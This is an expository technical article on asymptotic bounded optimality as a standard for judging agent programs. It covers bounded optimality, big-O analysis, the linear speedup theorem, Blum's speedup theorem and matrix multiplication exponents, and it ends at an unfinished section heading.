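# Asymptotic bounded optimality: judging an agent program up to a constant factor in machine speed

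## Agent programs, machines and the efficiency of algorithms

Asymptotic bounded optimality (ABO) is a standard for judging the program of an artificial agent, a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them. A program meets the standard if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as every other program does on the original machine. The computer scientists Stuart Russell, then at Berkeley, and Devika Subramanian, then at Cornell, fully defined the standard in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). ABO combines bounded optimality, from artificial intelligence, with asymptotic efficiency, from the theory of algorithms. A program is bounded optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine. In the theory of algorithms, researchers compare programs by how fast their running times grow and ignore constant factors.

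### Programs, machines and value

Russell and Subramanian divide time into ticks. At each tick the agent receives a percept (its sensor input) and emits an action. An *agent function* maps every possible history of percepts to an action. The environment, E, has a starting state, a transition rule that determines the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a filter that determines how much of the state the agent perceives. A utility function scores the whole resulting history of states. The designer has this function, and the definitions don't require the program to contain a copy of it. An environment and its utility function together form a *task environment*.

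An agent function is only a table on paper. What a designer writes is an *agent program*, l, and a program does nothing until some machine M runs it. In one tick M executes a finite number of the program's instructions, updates its internal state and puts out an action, which may be a null action if the program is still working. The same l therefore produces one agent function on a slow machine and another on a fast one, where its answers come some ticks earlier. So the value of a program depends on three things:

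V(l, M, E) = the utility of the history that results when M runs l in E.

If a designer faces a class of environments with known probabilities instead of a single environment, V is the expected utility over the class.

Chess under tournament rules shows why the formula has to include the machine. Let E be games against human grandmasters and M an ordinary personal computer. Some agent function earns the highest expected score, and a *perfectly rational* agent, in the sense of classical decision theory, is one that has this function. Russell and Subramanian claim that no program for the PC implements it. A program that searches every line of play to its end would eventually pick the right move, but the clock is part of the environment. The program is still emitting null actions when its time runs out, so it loses the game.

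Such a program is *calculatively rational*, meaning it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began deliberating. The definition doesn't limit how long this can take, and for chess Russell and Subramanian suggest a delay 10⁵⁰ times too long.

An agent function is computable if some program eventually returns the outputs it specifies, and feasible on a machine M if some program running on M returns those outputs at the right time steps. The feasible functions are a far smaller set than the computable ones, and usually exclude the perfectly rational agent function.

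One repair is to count thinking as a cost. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this in 1971 as "type II" rationality: for each decision, the agent should carry out the computations and take the action that together yield the most utility, deliberation costs included. Russell and Subramanian object that somebody has to find the best computations, and that finding them is itself a computation, often a harder one than the original problem. Their own way out is to stop optimising over moves or over trains of thought and to optimise over programs, since programs are what a designer controls. Write L(M) for the set of all programs that M can run. A *bounded-optimal* program for M in E is then

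l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all l in L(M),

or in words, a program that no other program for the same machine beats in the given environments.

Some program always satisfies this definition, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a PC with 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 2²⁶ bits, about 67 million, which leaves room for 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Far fewer of them play legal chess. At least one of those has the best expected score under tournament conditions and is therefore bounded optimal, though nobody knows which one.

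A toy case from the same article gives the designer three decision procedures. One takes 2 seconds and returns an action worth 0.2, another takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the slowest takes 7 seconds for 0.7. With a fixed deadline, the best program runs the single most valuable procedure that finishes in time. If the deadline is 6 seconds, the bounded-optimal program runs the 5-second procedure and gets 0.5. On a machine 20 per cent faster, the 7-second procedure finishes in about 5.8 seconds, so the program that runs it is bounded optimal instead. On a machine 20 per cent slower than the original, the 5-second procedure needs 6.25 seconds and misses the deadline, so the bounded-optimal program runs the 2-second procedure.

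The term "bounded optimality" is older than these definitions. Eric Horvitz's *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, a paper for a 1987 workshop in Seattle, discusses medical systems that have to act before they can finish a full probabilistic analysis. In the proceedings text, Horvitz applied the term to a system's choice among its available inference strategies. The system should pick the one with the highest expected value after subtracting the loss caused by delay. Herbert Simon had earlier made the general point that time and powers of deliberation are limited, but he mostly studied *satisficing*, which means searching until some answer is good enough. On the web page *Bounded optimality*, Horvitz distinguishes his goal from Simon's because his own systems are supposed to optimise within their constraints.

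Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Do the right thing*, treated rationality as a property of programs within a finite architecture rather than of individual decisions. Russell, Subramanian and Parr (1993) named asymptotic bounded optimality in the abstract of their conference paper, *Provably Bounded Optimal Agents*. The journal article followed in May 1995.

### Running times and their constants

Complexity theorists had a well-tried way of comparing algorithms without tying the comparison to one computer. They take a problem with inputs of every size, such as putting a list of n items in order, and look at each algorithm's worst case. Write T(a, n) for the longest time that algorithm a takes on any input of size n. The algorithm has complexity O(f(n)), read "big-O of f of n", if there are constants k and n0 such that

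T(a, n) ≤ k · f(n) for every n > n0.

The constant k absorbs any fixed multiple. The threshold n0 exempts small inputs, on which start-up costs and the like can dominate.

Two sorting methods illustrate the role of these constants. Insertion sort inserts each item in turn into its place among those already sorted, and its work grows as n² in the worst case. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way and merges the results, and its work grows as n log n. Mergesort does more bookkeeping per item. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that insertion sort takes 2n² steps and mergesort takes 64 n log₂ n.

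| Items (n) | Insertion sort, steps | Mergesort, steps |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 256 | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| 1,024 | 2,097,152 | 655,360 |
| 1,048,576 | about 2.2 trillion | about 1.3 billion |

Mergesort's running time grows more slowly than insertion sort's, but on 16 items mergesort takes eight times as long. The two take the same time on 256 items, and on a million items mergesort is about 1,600 times faster. Running insertion sort on a machine ten times faster than mergesort's only moves the tie from 256 items to about 3,800.

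Big-O describes one algorithm at a time. To say that an algorithm is as good as any, Russell and Subramanian use a definition that leaves f out altogether. Algorithm a is *classically optimal* if there are constants k and n0 such that, for every rival algorithm a′ for the same problem and every n > n0,

T(a, n) ≤ k · T(a′, n).

The definition fixes the constants k and n0 before the rival algorithm is chosen, so the same pair must hold against every algorithm for the problem, including those that nobody has written yet. Testing a against known algorithms cannot establish this, so one needs a lower bound on the problem itself.

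Such a bound exists for sorting by comparisons. A list of n different items can arrive in n! orders, and each comparison has two outcomes, so any method needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in its worst case, which is at least half of n log₂ n. If each comparison takes at least one step, mergesort, at 64 n log₂ n steps, is within a factor of k = 128 of every method that sorts by comparisons. No constant k works for insertion sort, because its running time is n / (32 log₂ n) times mergesort's, and this ratio grows without limit.

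Theorists discard constant factors, even one as large as 64, because they depend so heavily on the machine, though doing so is reckless for someone who only ever sorts 16 items. A processor twice as fast halves the time behind every entry in the table but doesn't change how quickly that time grows. A different instruction set changes what counts as one step. Russell and Subramanian give the example of replacing "multiply by 2" with a one-bit shift to the left, which nobody regards as a real advance, whereas everybody regards going from n² to n log n as one.

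For Turing machines, a theorem supports the habit of ignoring constant factors in running time. A Turing machine is an idealised computer in which a control unit with finitely many states reads and writes symbols on one or more endless tapes, one square of each tape at a time. In *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, Hartmanis and Stearns (1965) classified infinite binary sequences by the time T(n) within which a machine with several tapes can print the first n digits. They proved that T and kT define the same class for every positive computable number k, however small. This result, the *linear speedup theorem*, means that if one Turing machine can print the digits within time T, another can print them within half that time, or a thousandth of it.

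The proof begins by halving the running time. A machine's next two operations depend only on its control state, the symbols under its heads and the symbols on the squares next to them. Hartmanis and Stearns therefore construct a new machine in which each tape square holds a pair of the old symbols, and the control unit has extra memory for the symbols around the old head's position. The new machine always has the information it needs to perform two old operations in one. Repeating the construction m times divides the running time by 2^m.

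The step count does not reflect the larger machine that the speedup requires. Packing symbols in pairs squares the size of the alphabet and enlarges the control unit, so the faster machine amounts to better hardware, and an engineer with a given chip cannot make this change. The speedup is also limited when the machine must first read and re-encode an input of length n. The usual textbook bound for dividing a running time f(n) by c is therefore f(n)/c + 2n + 3. Still, the theorem gave Hartmanis and Stearns the kind of classification they wanted, with classes that do not depend on the speed of the machine's components.

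### Why the strict notion needed loosening

Bounded optimality, by contrast, depends on the machine. In the toy case above, changing the machine's speed by 20 per cent changed which program was best, so a proof that a program is bounded optimal on M may not hold for next year's model. Such proofs are also hard to obtain. Das, a computer scientist at the University of California at San Diego, accepts bounded optimality as the right goal for agent design but points out that designing a provably bounded-optimal agent will typically be impossible, because the design problem is intractable. He adds that it is not obvious how to determine which problems the agent should expect.

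In *Defining Intelligence*, an Edge conversation, Russell recommends beginning with very restricted machines and environments, for which one can find the best program and prove that it is the best. This approach works, and the 1995 article contains several such results for programs made of simple decision procedures. But each result holds only for the kind of machine assumed in its proof.

Russell and Subramanian propose asymptotic bounded optimality as a weaker standard because the strict notion may be "too strong to allow many interesting, general results". They cite the precedent of complexity theory, where in their words "absolute efficiency is the aim, asymptotic efficiency is the game". Looser definitions let theorists build on earlier results and state findings that still hold when the implementation changes. Theorists can also analyse an algorithm that calls others as subroutines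 without counting the exact steps in each, which appeals to anyone who hopes to build a large agent from parts.

Big-O analysis could not be applied directly to agents. Horvitz objected in 1987 that complexity theorists give an answer full value if the algorithm finishes and none if it does not, even though a partly sorted file can be useful. An agent program may stop early on purpose and accept a worse answer, so its running time alone is a poor measure of how good it is. Russell and Subramanian therefore compare values where the classical definition compares running times, and they apply the constant factor to the machine's speed. The program being judged runs on kM, a machine k times faster than M, while its rivals run on M.

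## Stating that a program is asymptotically bounded optimal

Russell and Subramanian give two definitions of ABO, one for the worst environment a program may face and one for the average over a class of environments, written E from here on. Running the program on the faster machine kM does not speed up the environment.

The worst-case definition also needs a number n that measures how complex an environment is, such as the number of items in a list or the number of cities on a travelling salesman's tour. Write V*(l, M, n, E) for the lowest value that program l earns on machine M in any environment of complexity n in the class. The program is *worst-case ABO* in E on M if there are constants k and n0 such that, for every rival program l′ and every n > n0,

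V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E).

Once environments are complex enough, l on the faster machine does at least as well in its worst environment as any rival l′ on the original machine does in its own. These two environments may differ, so l can do worse than l′ in many individual cases and still meet the standard. Russell and Subramanian describe such a program as "basically along the right lines", since it needs only a faster machine.

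The average-case definition needs probabilities for the environments in the class, so that V(l, M, E) is an expected utility. A program l is *average-case ABO* in E on M if there is a constant k such that, for every rival l′,

V(l, kM, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E).

Despite the name, this formula involves no limit. It has no n and no threshold, and it compares single numbers rather than rates of growth. Suppose a program must sort lists of up to 1,024 items, mixed in any proportions, and a correctly sorted list is worth more the sooner it arrives. Any program needs at least one step to write out each item, so at least n steps in total. Insertion sort takes 2n² steps, which is at most 2n times as long and never more than 2,048 times. It is therefore average-case ABO with k = 2,048. Insertion sort can still be average-case ABO when lists of every length are allowed, because the probabilities add up to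 one, so very long lists must be rare. Under the worst-case definition, as under the classical one, no k is large enough for insertion sort if lists can grow without limit.

A designer who wants both averages and growth rates could take the expected value at each size n and require the inequality for every n above some n0. Russell and Subramanian instead use the worst-case definition for the rest of their article and remark that the average-case one gives almost identical results. Under either definition, they would be happy with an ABO program "unless k were enormous".

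### What a claimant has to choose

To make a complete claim that program l is ABO, one has to name the machine, the class of environments and the value function, and settle several things that the definitions leave open.

The claim that a program is asymptotically bounded optimal depends partly on the measure n, which Russell and Subramanian require only to be suitable. If n is the number of items in a list to be sorted, replacing it with its square makes no difference, because the same lists are grouped together and the groups stay in the same order. Grouping the lists differently can make the claim useless. For example, if n is the number of pairs of items in the wrong order, the lists with exactly ten such pairs can be arbitrarily long, so every program's running time within that group has no upper limit. The same is true of the other groups. If value falls towards zero with time, the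 worst result in each group is then equally bad for every program, and every program counts as asymptotically bounded optimal.

Whether a program meets the standard depends on the class as well as the measure. Insertion sort fails the worst-case standard on arbitrary lists, but it passes if no item ever starts more than three places from where it belongs, because it then moves each item past only a few others and its running time grows in proportion to n. Mergesort, in the plain form that always splits and merges the whole list, fails on this restricted class because it still takes time proportional to n log n.

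Another choice is between the worst case and the average. The computer scientist Tim Roughgarden calls worst-case analysis a modelling choice. It replaces an algorithm's whole record on inputs of a given size with its poorest result, and so ranks two algorithms even if each beats the other on some inputs. V* does the same for agents, but one environment at each size in which no program can succeed is enough to spoil the comparison. If a class of delivery problems includes, for every number of stops, one town whose only bridge is down, every program earns nothing there and V* is zero for all of them. Under the average-case definition, programs can still be compared by their results in the other towns. But this definition needs probabilities that the designer may not have, and good results in common environments can make up for disasters in rare ones.

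The factor k can also multiply memory instead of speed. Russell and Subramanian distinguish *timewise* and *spacewise* ABO, and a program can be one without being the other. For example, a program might search a tree of possible moves with ten choices at each step. Breadth-first search examines all positions one move ahead, then all positions two moves ahead, and keeps the latest layer in memory. Depth-first search follows one line to its end before trying the next, and stores little more than that line. Both take about the same number of steps to examine the whole tree to a given depth. But each extra level multiplies the memory breadth-first search needs by ten, so a thousand times the memory lets it search only three levels deeper, and no constant factor in memory is enough for it to match depth-first search.

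Finally, anyone claiming that a program is ABO must say which programs it is being compared with. The definitions refer to "every l′", which naturally means every program that M can run, the set L(M), but in practice a proof may cover far fewer. For example, mergesort is within a factor of 128 of every method that sorts by comparing items. But if the items are whole numbers of a fixed length, a program can instead distribute them into bins digit by digit, in time proportional to n. If the comparison includes such programs, mergesort is no longer worst-case ABO. Similarly, in the toy case with three decision procedures, the best program is only the best arrangement of those three, and a better procedure may exist.

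### Why k comes before the rival

In both definitions, the claimant must choose k before seeing any rival, as in the definition of a classically optimal algorithm. Reversing the order gives the much weaker statement that for every rival there is some k, possibly different each time, with which l does at least as well.

Leonid Levin's universal search, a general method from 1973, shows how much the two can differ. Jürgen Schmidhuber describes it in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*. The method assigns a probability P(p) to every program p. In phase i it runs each program for up to 2^i · P(p) steps, and it continues through the phases until some program solves the task. Suppose that program p would solve it in t steps. Then p has enough time in the first phase for which 2^i · P(p) is at least t. In that phase 2^i is less than 2t/P(p), unless it is the first phase of the search. Phase i takes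 at most 2^i steps, since the probabilities add up to no more than one, and all the phases together take less than twice as many steps as this bound for the last phase. Universal search therefore finishes in fewer than 4t/P(p) steps.

So if p has probability one in a thousand, universal search takes at most 4,000 times as long as p. This factor is constant for a given p, but it depends on p's probability. With infinitely many programs, the probabilities must come arbitrarily close to zero, so the argument gives no single k that covers every rival.

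Sometimes the weaker statement, which lets k depend on l′, is enough. If one program is already within a constant factor of all the others, then any program within a constant factor of that one is also within a constant factor of them all, and the two constants multiply. If there are only finitely many rivals, the largest k and the largest n0 that any of them requires will work for all of them. This assumes that extra speed never hurts l, but it can. For example, a program that times itself by counting its own instructions would act too early on a faster machine. The order of k and l′ still matters on a real machine, even though it can run only finitely many programs, as Russell stresses, because the largest k may be absurdly large. On the 8-megabyte PC, universal search with equal probabilities for all programs would have a k four times as large as the number of possible programs.

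The threshold n0 must also be fixed before the rival program is chosen, and a claimant can keep k small by letting n0 grow. In a survey titled *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber describes an algorithm that spends part of its time looking for proofs that candidate programs are correct and fast, and concentrates on the programs with the best proven time bounds. It is as fast as the fastest solver for the given problem class, up to a factor of at most 1 + ε, where ε can be any positive number, and an additive constant that doesn't depend on the problem instance. Schmidhuber concedes that this constant may be too large to ignore in practice. If it were 10¹² steps, it would add one per cent or less only on problems that take the fastest solver at least 10¹⁴ steps. A claim with k near 1 would therefore need an n0 large enough to exclude smaller problems.

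### A faster machine instead of more time

In a footnote, Russell and Subramanian explain why they apply k to the machine's speed rather than to the running time, as the classical definition does. For an ordinary algorithm the two are equivalent, because it runs until it has the answer, and M executes as many steps in k times the original time as kM does in the original time.

But an agent program may stop by design, so we can't simply let it run k times longer. Suppose a decision procedure takes 7 seconds to return an action worth 0.7, and each second of delay reduces that value by 0.05. Its net value is 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35. On a machine twice as fast, it acts after 3.5 seconds and its net value is 0.525. Allowing it 14 seconds on the original machine doesn't help, since it still finishes after 7. If it had to wait the full 14 seconds before acting, its net value would fall to 0.

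Slowing down the entire environment by a factor of k would work in theory. In the example, this halves the cost per second, and the program again nets 0.525. Russell and Subramanian call this option "a less realistic version" of their own. One of their examples of a steady time cost is keeping a taxi waiting, where the passenger can perhaps buy a faster computer but can't slow the meter.

### When the environments outgrow the deadline

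The worst-case definition ignores every environment up to size n0, so it is meaningful only if the class contains environments of unlimited complexity, which Russell and Subramanian assume. If the class had a largest member, n0 could be set to its size and every program would pass. The definition is therefore trivial for ordinary chess if n measures the size of the board, because the board always has 64 squares. It is meaningful for chess on n-by-n boards and for the travelling salesman problem, which can have any number of cities.

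However, letting the environments grow is not enough if the time allowed stays the same. Suppose a program earns 1 for delivering a correctly sorted list within one second and 0 otherwise, and M executes a million steps per second. As before, insertion sort takes 2n² steps and mergesort takes 64 n log₂ n. The two programs' lowest values on M are as follows.

| Items (n) | Insertion sort | Mergesort | A program that does nothing |
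|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cleverer program than mergesort might sort 2,000 items, but no program can sort 2,000,000, because writing them out takes two million steps. For every n above a million, V*(l′, M, n, E) is 0 for every rival l′. Since no program can have a value below 0, every program, even one that does nothing, satisfies the worst-case definition with k = 1 and n0 = 1,000,000. Mergesort can handle lists about twice as long as insertion sort can (1,483 items against 707), but this advantage doesn't count because both lengths are below n0.

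The worst-case claim is empty for any problem, not only sorting, in which the deadline is fixed, a late answer earns the lowest possible value, and the work needed in the hardest environments of size n grows without limit as n increases. This follows directly from the definition, though Russell and Subramanian don't discuss it and it appears to be unpublished. It affects a central case, since a fixed deadline is one of the three kinds of time pressure they study, and their most general construction assembles programs that are each ABO for some fixed deadline. Their worked examples avoid this difficulty because they assume that the quality of a procedure's answer depends only on how long the procedure runs, not on the complexity of the input. The classical problems, for which ABO coincides with classical optimality, also avoid it, because a correct answer there keeps some positive value however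 late it comes.

The average-case definition still works under a fixed deadline because it does not exempt small environments. Suppose lists of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 items are equally likely. On machine M, insertion sort scores an average of 1/3 and mergesort 2/3, and no program can score more than 1. Insertion sort reaches 1 on a machine eight times faster, and mergesort on one less than twice as fast, so both meet the definition. The idle program does not, because it scores 0 at any speed.

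A designer can keep the worst-case definition by letting the deadline grow with n. If the deadline is 64 n log₂ n steps of M, mergesort always just finishes, so it earns 1 at every size and passes with k = 1. The idle program fails, and so does insertion sort. On a machine a thousand times faster, insertion sort meets the deadline for up to about 615,000 items, but for every k there is a length beyond which it is too slow.

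Which programs pass depends on how fast the deadline grows. If it allows only n/2 steps, no program can even write out the list, and the claim is as empty as before. Anyone making the claim should therefore show that, for arbitrarily large n, at least one program on M earns more than the minimum. If the deadline allows 2n² steps, insertion sort passes along with mergesort. The deadline should also resemble the real one. A firm that plans delivery routes overnight can start earlier when there are more stops, so the time allowed can grow with the number of stops. In Russell and Subramanian's example of a machine that reads postcodes and sorts mail, the time allowed can't grow with the difficulty of a letter, because the next one arrives on schedule however illegible the present one is.

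Where the deadline can't move, the designer can give credit for partial answers, as with Horvitz's partly sorted file. With the limit still at one second, a program could earn one point for each item in the longest opening stretch of the list that it has put in order by then. Insertion sort works from the front of the list, so it earns 707 points on any long list. A program that mergesorts the first 1,483 items earns 1,483. The idle program earns nothing and fails, so the claim is no longer trivial.

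But insertion sort now passes. On a machine 4.4 times faster, it matches the mergesorting rival. No program that sorts by comparisons can order more than about 119,000 items within a million steps, and insertion sort can handle that many when the speedup k is about 28,000. The fixed deadline caps the useful work at the same amount however long the list is, so the difference in growth rates doesn't affect the result. A k as large as 28,000 is a poor recommendation, but it satisfies the definition, which requires only that some k exist.

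A program must also be able to earn partial credit after seeing only part of the input. Suppose it earned points instead for the smallest items in the whole list. It can't be sure which item is smallest until it has looked at all n. If each look takes a step, no program can guarantee a single point on lists of more than a million items, so every program passes again.

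## Checking whether any program can meet the standard

A designer who aims for ABO needs to know that some program can achieve it. For problems with definite right answers, Russell and Subramanian link this question to an older one about algorithms. Their Theorem 8 concerns a *classical task environment*, in which a program receives one input of a problem P and earns a value that depends on its answer and its running time T:

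V(l, M, E) = u(T) if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong.

The function u is positive and decreasing, so a late correct answer is worth less than a prompt one but more than a wrong one. According to the theorem, a program is classically optimal for P exactly when it is worst-case ABO in the class of these environments, which contains one environment for each input. The article gives no proof, only the remark that the theorem "follows directly" from the definitions. Most of it does, but the full proof needs some conditions that the article doesn't mention.

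### The proof in both directions

Suppose that algorithm a is classically optimal with constants k and n0, and take any size n above n0. On kM, algorithm a needs 1/k of the time it needs on M, so its longest time is T(a, n)/k. The longest time earns the lowest value, because u is decreasing:

V*(a, kM, n, E) = u(T(a, n)/k).

Now let l′ be a rival on M. If l′ fails on some input of size n, its lowest value is 0 and a does better. If l′ is an algorithm for P, classical optimality gives T(a, n)/k ≤ T(l′, n), and therefore

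u(T(a, n)/k) ≥ u(T(l′, n)) = V*(l′, M, n, E).

This is the inequality that worst-case ABO requires.

But l′ might also be right on every input of size n and wrong at some other size. Classical optimality compares a only with algorithms for P, and l′ isn't one. We can turn l′ into an algorithm for P by checking the input's size, then running l′ if the size is n and a otherwise. At size n, this algorithm takes as long as l′ plus the time for the check. The proof then works with a somewhat larger k, provided the check takes at most a fixed multiple of the time l′ takes.

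For the other direction, suppose that l is worst-case ABO with constants k and n0, and let a′ be any algorithm for P. Since a′ is always correct, its lowest value is positive at every size. The lowest value of l must be positive too for every n above n0, so l is correct on all inputs of those sizes, and

u(T(l, n)/k) ≥ u(T(a′, n)).

If u is strictly decreasing, then T(l, n)/k ≤ T(a′, n), because a longer time would give a strictly lower value of u. This inequality is classical optimality. If u is constant over some range, this inference can fail, and Russell and Subramanian's phrase "positive decreasing" does not clearly rule out such functions.

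Suppose a correctly sorted list is worth 1 if it arrives within a million steps and 0.5 if it arrives later. No program can write out more than a million items in a million steps, so on longer lists every correct sorting program on M earns exactly 0.5, however fast it is. Insertion sort is therefore worst-case ABO with k = 1 and n0 = 1,000,000, although it is not classically optimal. A program that does nothing still fails the standard, because it earns 0.

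When u(T) = 1/T, which is strictly decreasing, insertion sort fails the standard, as it should, because no constant speedup k lets it match mergesort on long lists.

The proof also works under a slightly weaker condition than strict decrease. Suppose a firm pays 1/h for an answer that arrives in the h-th hour. The payment is constant within each hour, but doubling any time longer than an hour moves the answer into a later hour, which pays less. So once inputs are large enough that every program takes more than an hour, an ABO program takes less than 2k times as long as any rival. It is therefore classically optimal, with 2k in place of k.

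The remaining gap concerns inputs of size n0 or smaller. A version of mergesort that returns every list of fewer than ten items unsorted is still worst-case ABO, with n0 = 9, but it is useless to someone whose lists are all that short. It can't be classically optimal, because Russell and Subramanian require an algorithm to end with a correct solution on every input. A designer who knows n0 can repair such a program by passing small inputs to any correct method, however slow. Theorem 8 is therefore exact only for programs that are correct on all inputs.

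### Rivals built for a single size

By Theorem 8, a designer can prove that an ABO program exists by finding a lower bound on the running time of every algorithm for the problem. Sorting by comparisons has such a bound, log₂(n!), which shows that mergesort's running time is within a factor of 128 of every other comparison sort's. Mergesort is therefore worst-case ABO among programs that sort by comparing items.

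This bound holds at each length separately, so even a program that sorts only lists of 1,024 items needs about 8,769 comparisons. The definitions require this kind of bound because they fix n0 before the rival program is chosen. For any n above n0, the rival may store the correct answers to all inputs of size n in a table and use an ordinary algorithm for every other size. A classically optimal program must stay within a factor of k of all these rivals.

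For some hard problems, no program can do this. Presburger arithmetic consists of statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication, such as "every number is either even or one more than an even number". Programs can decide whether any such statement is true, but they are necessarily slow. *Ten Years of Speedup* (van Emde Boas, 1975) reports that Fischer and Rabin proved a doubly exponential lower bound, which means that the worst-case time for statements of length n grows at least as fast as 2 to the power 2^(cn), for some positive constant c.

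With s symbols, however, there are only sⁿ statements of length n, so a rival program with a table of the answers for that length can search the whole table in singly exponential time. A classically optimal program would have to be about that fast at every length above n0, which Fischer and Rabin showed is impossible. So under the definition as printed, Presburger arithmetic has no classically optimal program, and by Theorem 8 the matching environments have no worst-case ABO program if u is strictly decreasing. Russell and Subramanian don't discuss this consequence. It depends on the machine having room for tables of any size, which is true of the universal Turing machine they assume for classical environments.

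Letting n0 depend on the rival removes the difficulty. Van Emde Boas's definition of optimality does this by fixing the permitted overhead in advance but allowing each rival its own finite set of exceptions. A table for one size then makes no difference, because the comparison can start above that size. If the definition of ABO is changed in the same way and the rivals are limited to algorithms for P, both directions of the proof still hold.

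### Problems without a best program

Some problems have no optimal program even under the looser definition. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967 with his *speedup theorem*. In van Emde Boas's version, one begins by choosing any computable function R with R(t) greater than t, however steep. There is then a computable function f with the following property. For every program that computes f, with running time T(x) on input x, another program computes f in time T′(x) such that

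R(T′(x)) ≤ T(x) for all but finitely many inputs x.

With R(t) = 2^t, apart from the finitely many exceptions, the new program takes at most 1,000 steps on any input where the old one takes 2^1000. Another program can beat the new one in the same way, and this continues without end. Weisstein, in *Blum's Speed-Up Theorem*, concludes that no algorithm for such a problem is "even nearly optimal".

To apply this to ABO, suppose that program a is classically optimal for f with constant k, and let a′ be the faster program for R(t) = 2^t. For n large enough that no exceptions remain, let t be the longest time a′ takes on any input of size n. On that input a takes at least 2^t steps. If a is optimal, it takes at most kt steps, so 2^t ≤ kt. Even if k is a million, this holds only up to t = 24. But t grows without limit as n increases, because van Emde Boas assumes that every program takes at least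 x steps on input x. So a is not classically optimal, and by Theorem 8 the matching environments have no worst-case ABO program if u is strictly decreasing.

Choosing n0 or k after seeing the rival doesn't help here, because the ratio between the two running times has no upper limit. Universal search doesn't contradict this, since it relies on a quick way to check proposed answers, which f doesn't have.

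The proof of Blum's theorem constructs f so that it differs from every program that is too fast. Number the programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and give each one a time limit on every input, with the limits falling steeply from each program to the next. To find f(x), run programs 0 to x on input x up to their limits, and strike out any that finish and aren't already struck out. Then set f(x) to one more than the largest output among the newly struck-out programs, or to a fixed value if there are none. Every struck-out program therefore gives a wrong answer for f on some input. A program that computes f is never struck out, so it must exceed its limit on all but finitely many inputs.

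The low-numbered programs have the longest limits and take the most time to run. But each can be struck out only once, so after some input the first u programs no longer affect f. A faster program for f stores the values up to that input in a table and, for later inputs, runs only the programs numbered u and above. A larger u gives a faster program.

Blum also proved that, if R is steep enough, no computable procedure turns every program for f into a faster one. The obstacle is the length of the table. Choosing it requires knowing when the last strike-out among the first u programs will happen, and some of those programs are never struck out. A designer facing such a problem would know that much faster programs exist but have no general method for finding them.

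Problems like f are contrived solely to defeat programs. In 1975 van Emde Boas thought it highly unlikely that a set constructed this way could also encode an interesting mathematical theory, and he knew of no such result. But these problems need not be astronomically hard. He cites a theorem by Schnorr and Stumpf that even running times barely above log x, roughly the time needed to read the digits of x, can sometimes be improved by more than any constant factor. The encyclopedia entry *Blum's speedup theorem*, citing a textbook by Douglas Bridges, states that in a topological sense, based on the Baire category theorem, almost all computable yes-or-no problems have speedup. This doesn't imply that people are likely to want these problems solved.

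An endless series of faster programs is also possible only on a machine that can hold arbitrarily long programs. Only finitely many different programs fit on a real machine, so at least one of them is bounded optimal and therefore average-case ABO with k = 1.

### Matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication is a more natural problem for which a family of algorithms has no best member. The school method multiplies two n-by-n matrices with n³ multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works when the four entries are themselves matrices, so a program can split large matrices into quarters, keep splitting those the same way, and finish with about n^2.81 multiplications.

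Theorists write ω for the infimum of all exponents c such that some algorithm multiplies the matrices in O(n^c) operations. An infimum need not be attained, so there may be no algorithm that runs in time O(n^ω), as the blog post *the meaning of omega* (2011) points out. In *On the Asymptotic Complexity of Matrix Multiplication* (1982), Coppersmith and Winograd studied algorithms that apply one fixed identity over and over to smaller blocks. They proved that no single algorithm of this kind attains ω, because given any of them, they could construct a better one.

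The identities they allowed are more general than Strassen's. An identity may compute several separate products at once, with an error that can be made as small as one likes. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, describes a surprising example due to Arnold Schönhage. Multiplying a column of four numbers by a row of four takes 16 multiplications, and multiplying a row of nine by a column of nine takes 9. Schönhage's identity does both with 17. He also showed how to obtain a bound on ω from such an identity. In this case one solves

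16^τ + 9^τ = 17,

and ω is at most 3τ, or about 2.548. Alman and Li (2026), in *Asymptotic Rank Speedup Theorems, Revisited*, state Coppersmith and Winograd's theorem in these terms: whichever identity of this kind one starts from, ω is strictly less than 3τ.

If we compare programs only within this family, then for any program with exponent c, there is another with a smaller exponent c′. The first program takes longer by a factor that grows like n^(c − c′), which eventually exceeds any constant k. So no program in the family is classically optimal within it, and if u is strictly decreasing, none is worst-case ABO either.

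The effect would be hard to notice on matrices of practical size. Li reports that three preprints from OpenAI lowered the best known upper bound on ω from 2.371177 to 2.25, a large step by the field's recent standards. Ignoring constant factors, a program with the old exponent would need a machine only about five times faster to match the new one at n = 1,000,000, and 100 times faster only at around n = 3 × 10¹⁶. OpenAI's argument established the exponent without explicitly constructing the algorithms. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) then constructed them.

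Alman and Li compare Coppersmith and Winograd's result with Blum's theorem, but note that Coppersmith and Winograd's result concerns an explicit problem of great interest. The proof also gives a systematic way to turn each identity into a better one. However, the result doesn't cover programs that switch to better identities as n grows. For large enough n, such a program would be faster than any program that keeps to one identity, but nobody knows whether it could run in time O(n^ω). The only known lower bound on ω is 2, which follows from the need to read and write n² entries. For matrix multiplication, theorists have no counterpart to the log₂(n!) bound that settles the question for sorting.

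## Building one program that meets the standard under any deadline

Even when an ABO program exists, it is only guaranteed to be ABO for one value function. A firm that makes mail-sorting machines doesn't know how fast each customer will feed letters through them, and the best program for a 2-second deadline may be a poor choice for a 10-second one. Russell and Subramanian therefore look for a single program that is ABO under many kinds of time pressure. They hope to use such programs in larger systems, where the time available to each part isn't known in advance.

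### One program for a family of value functions

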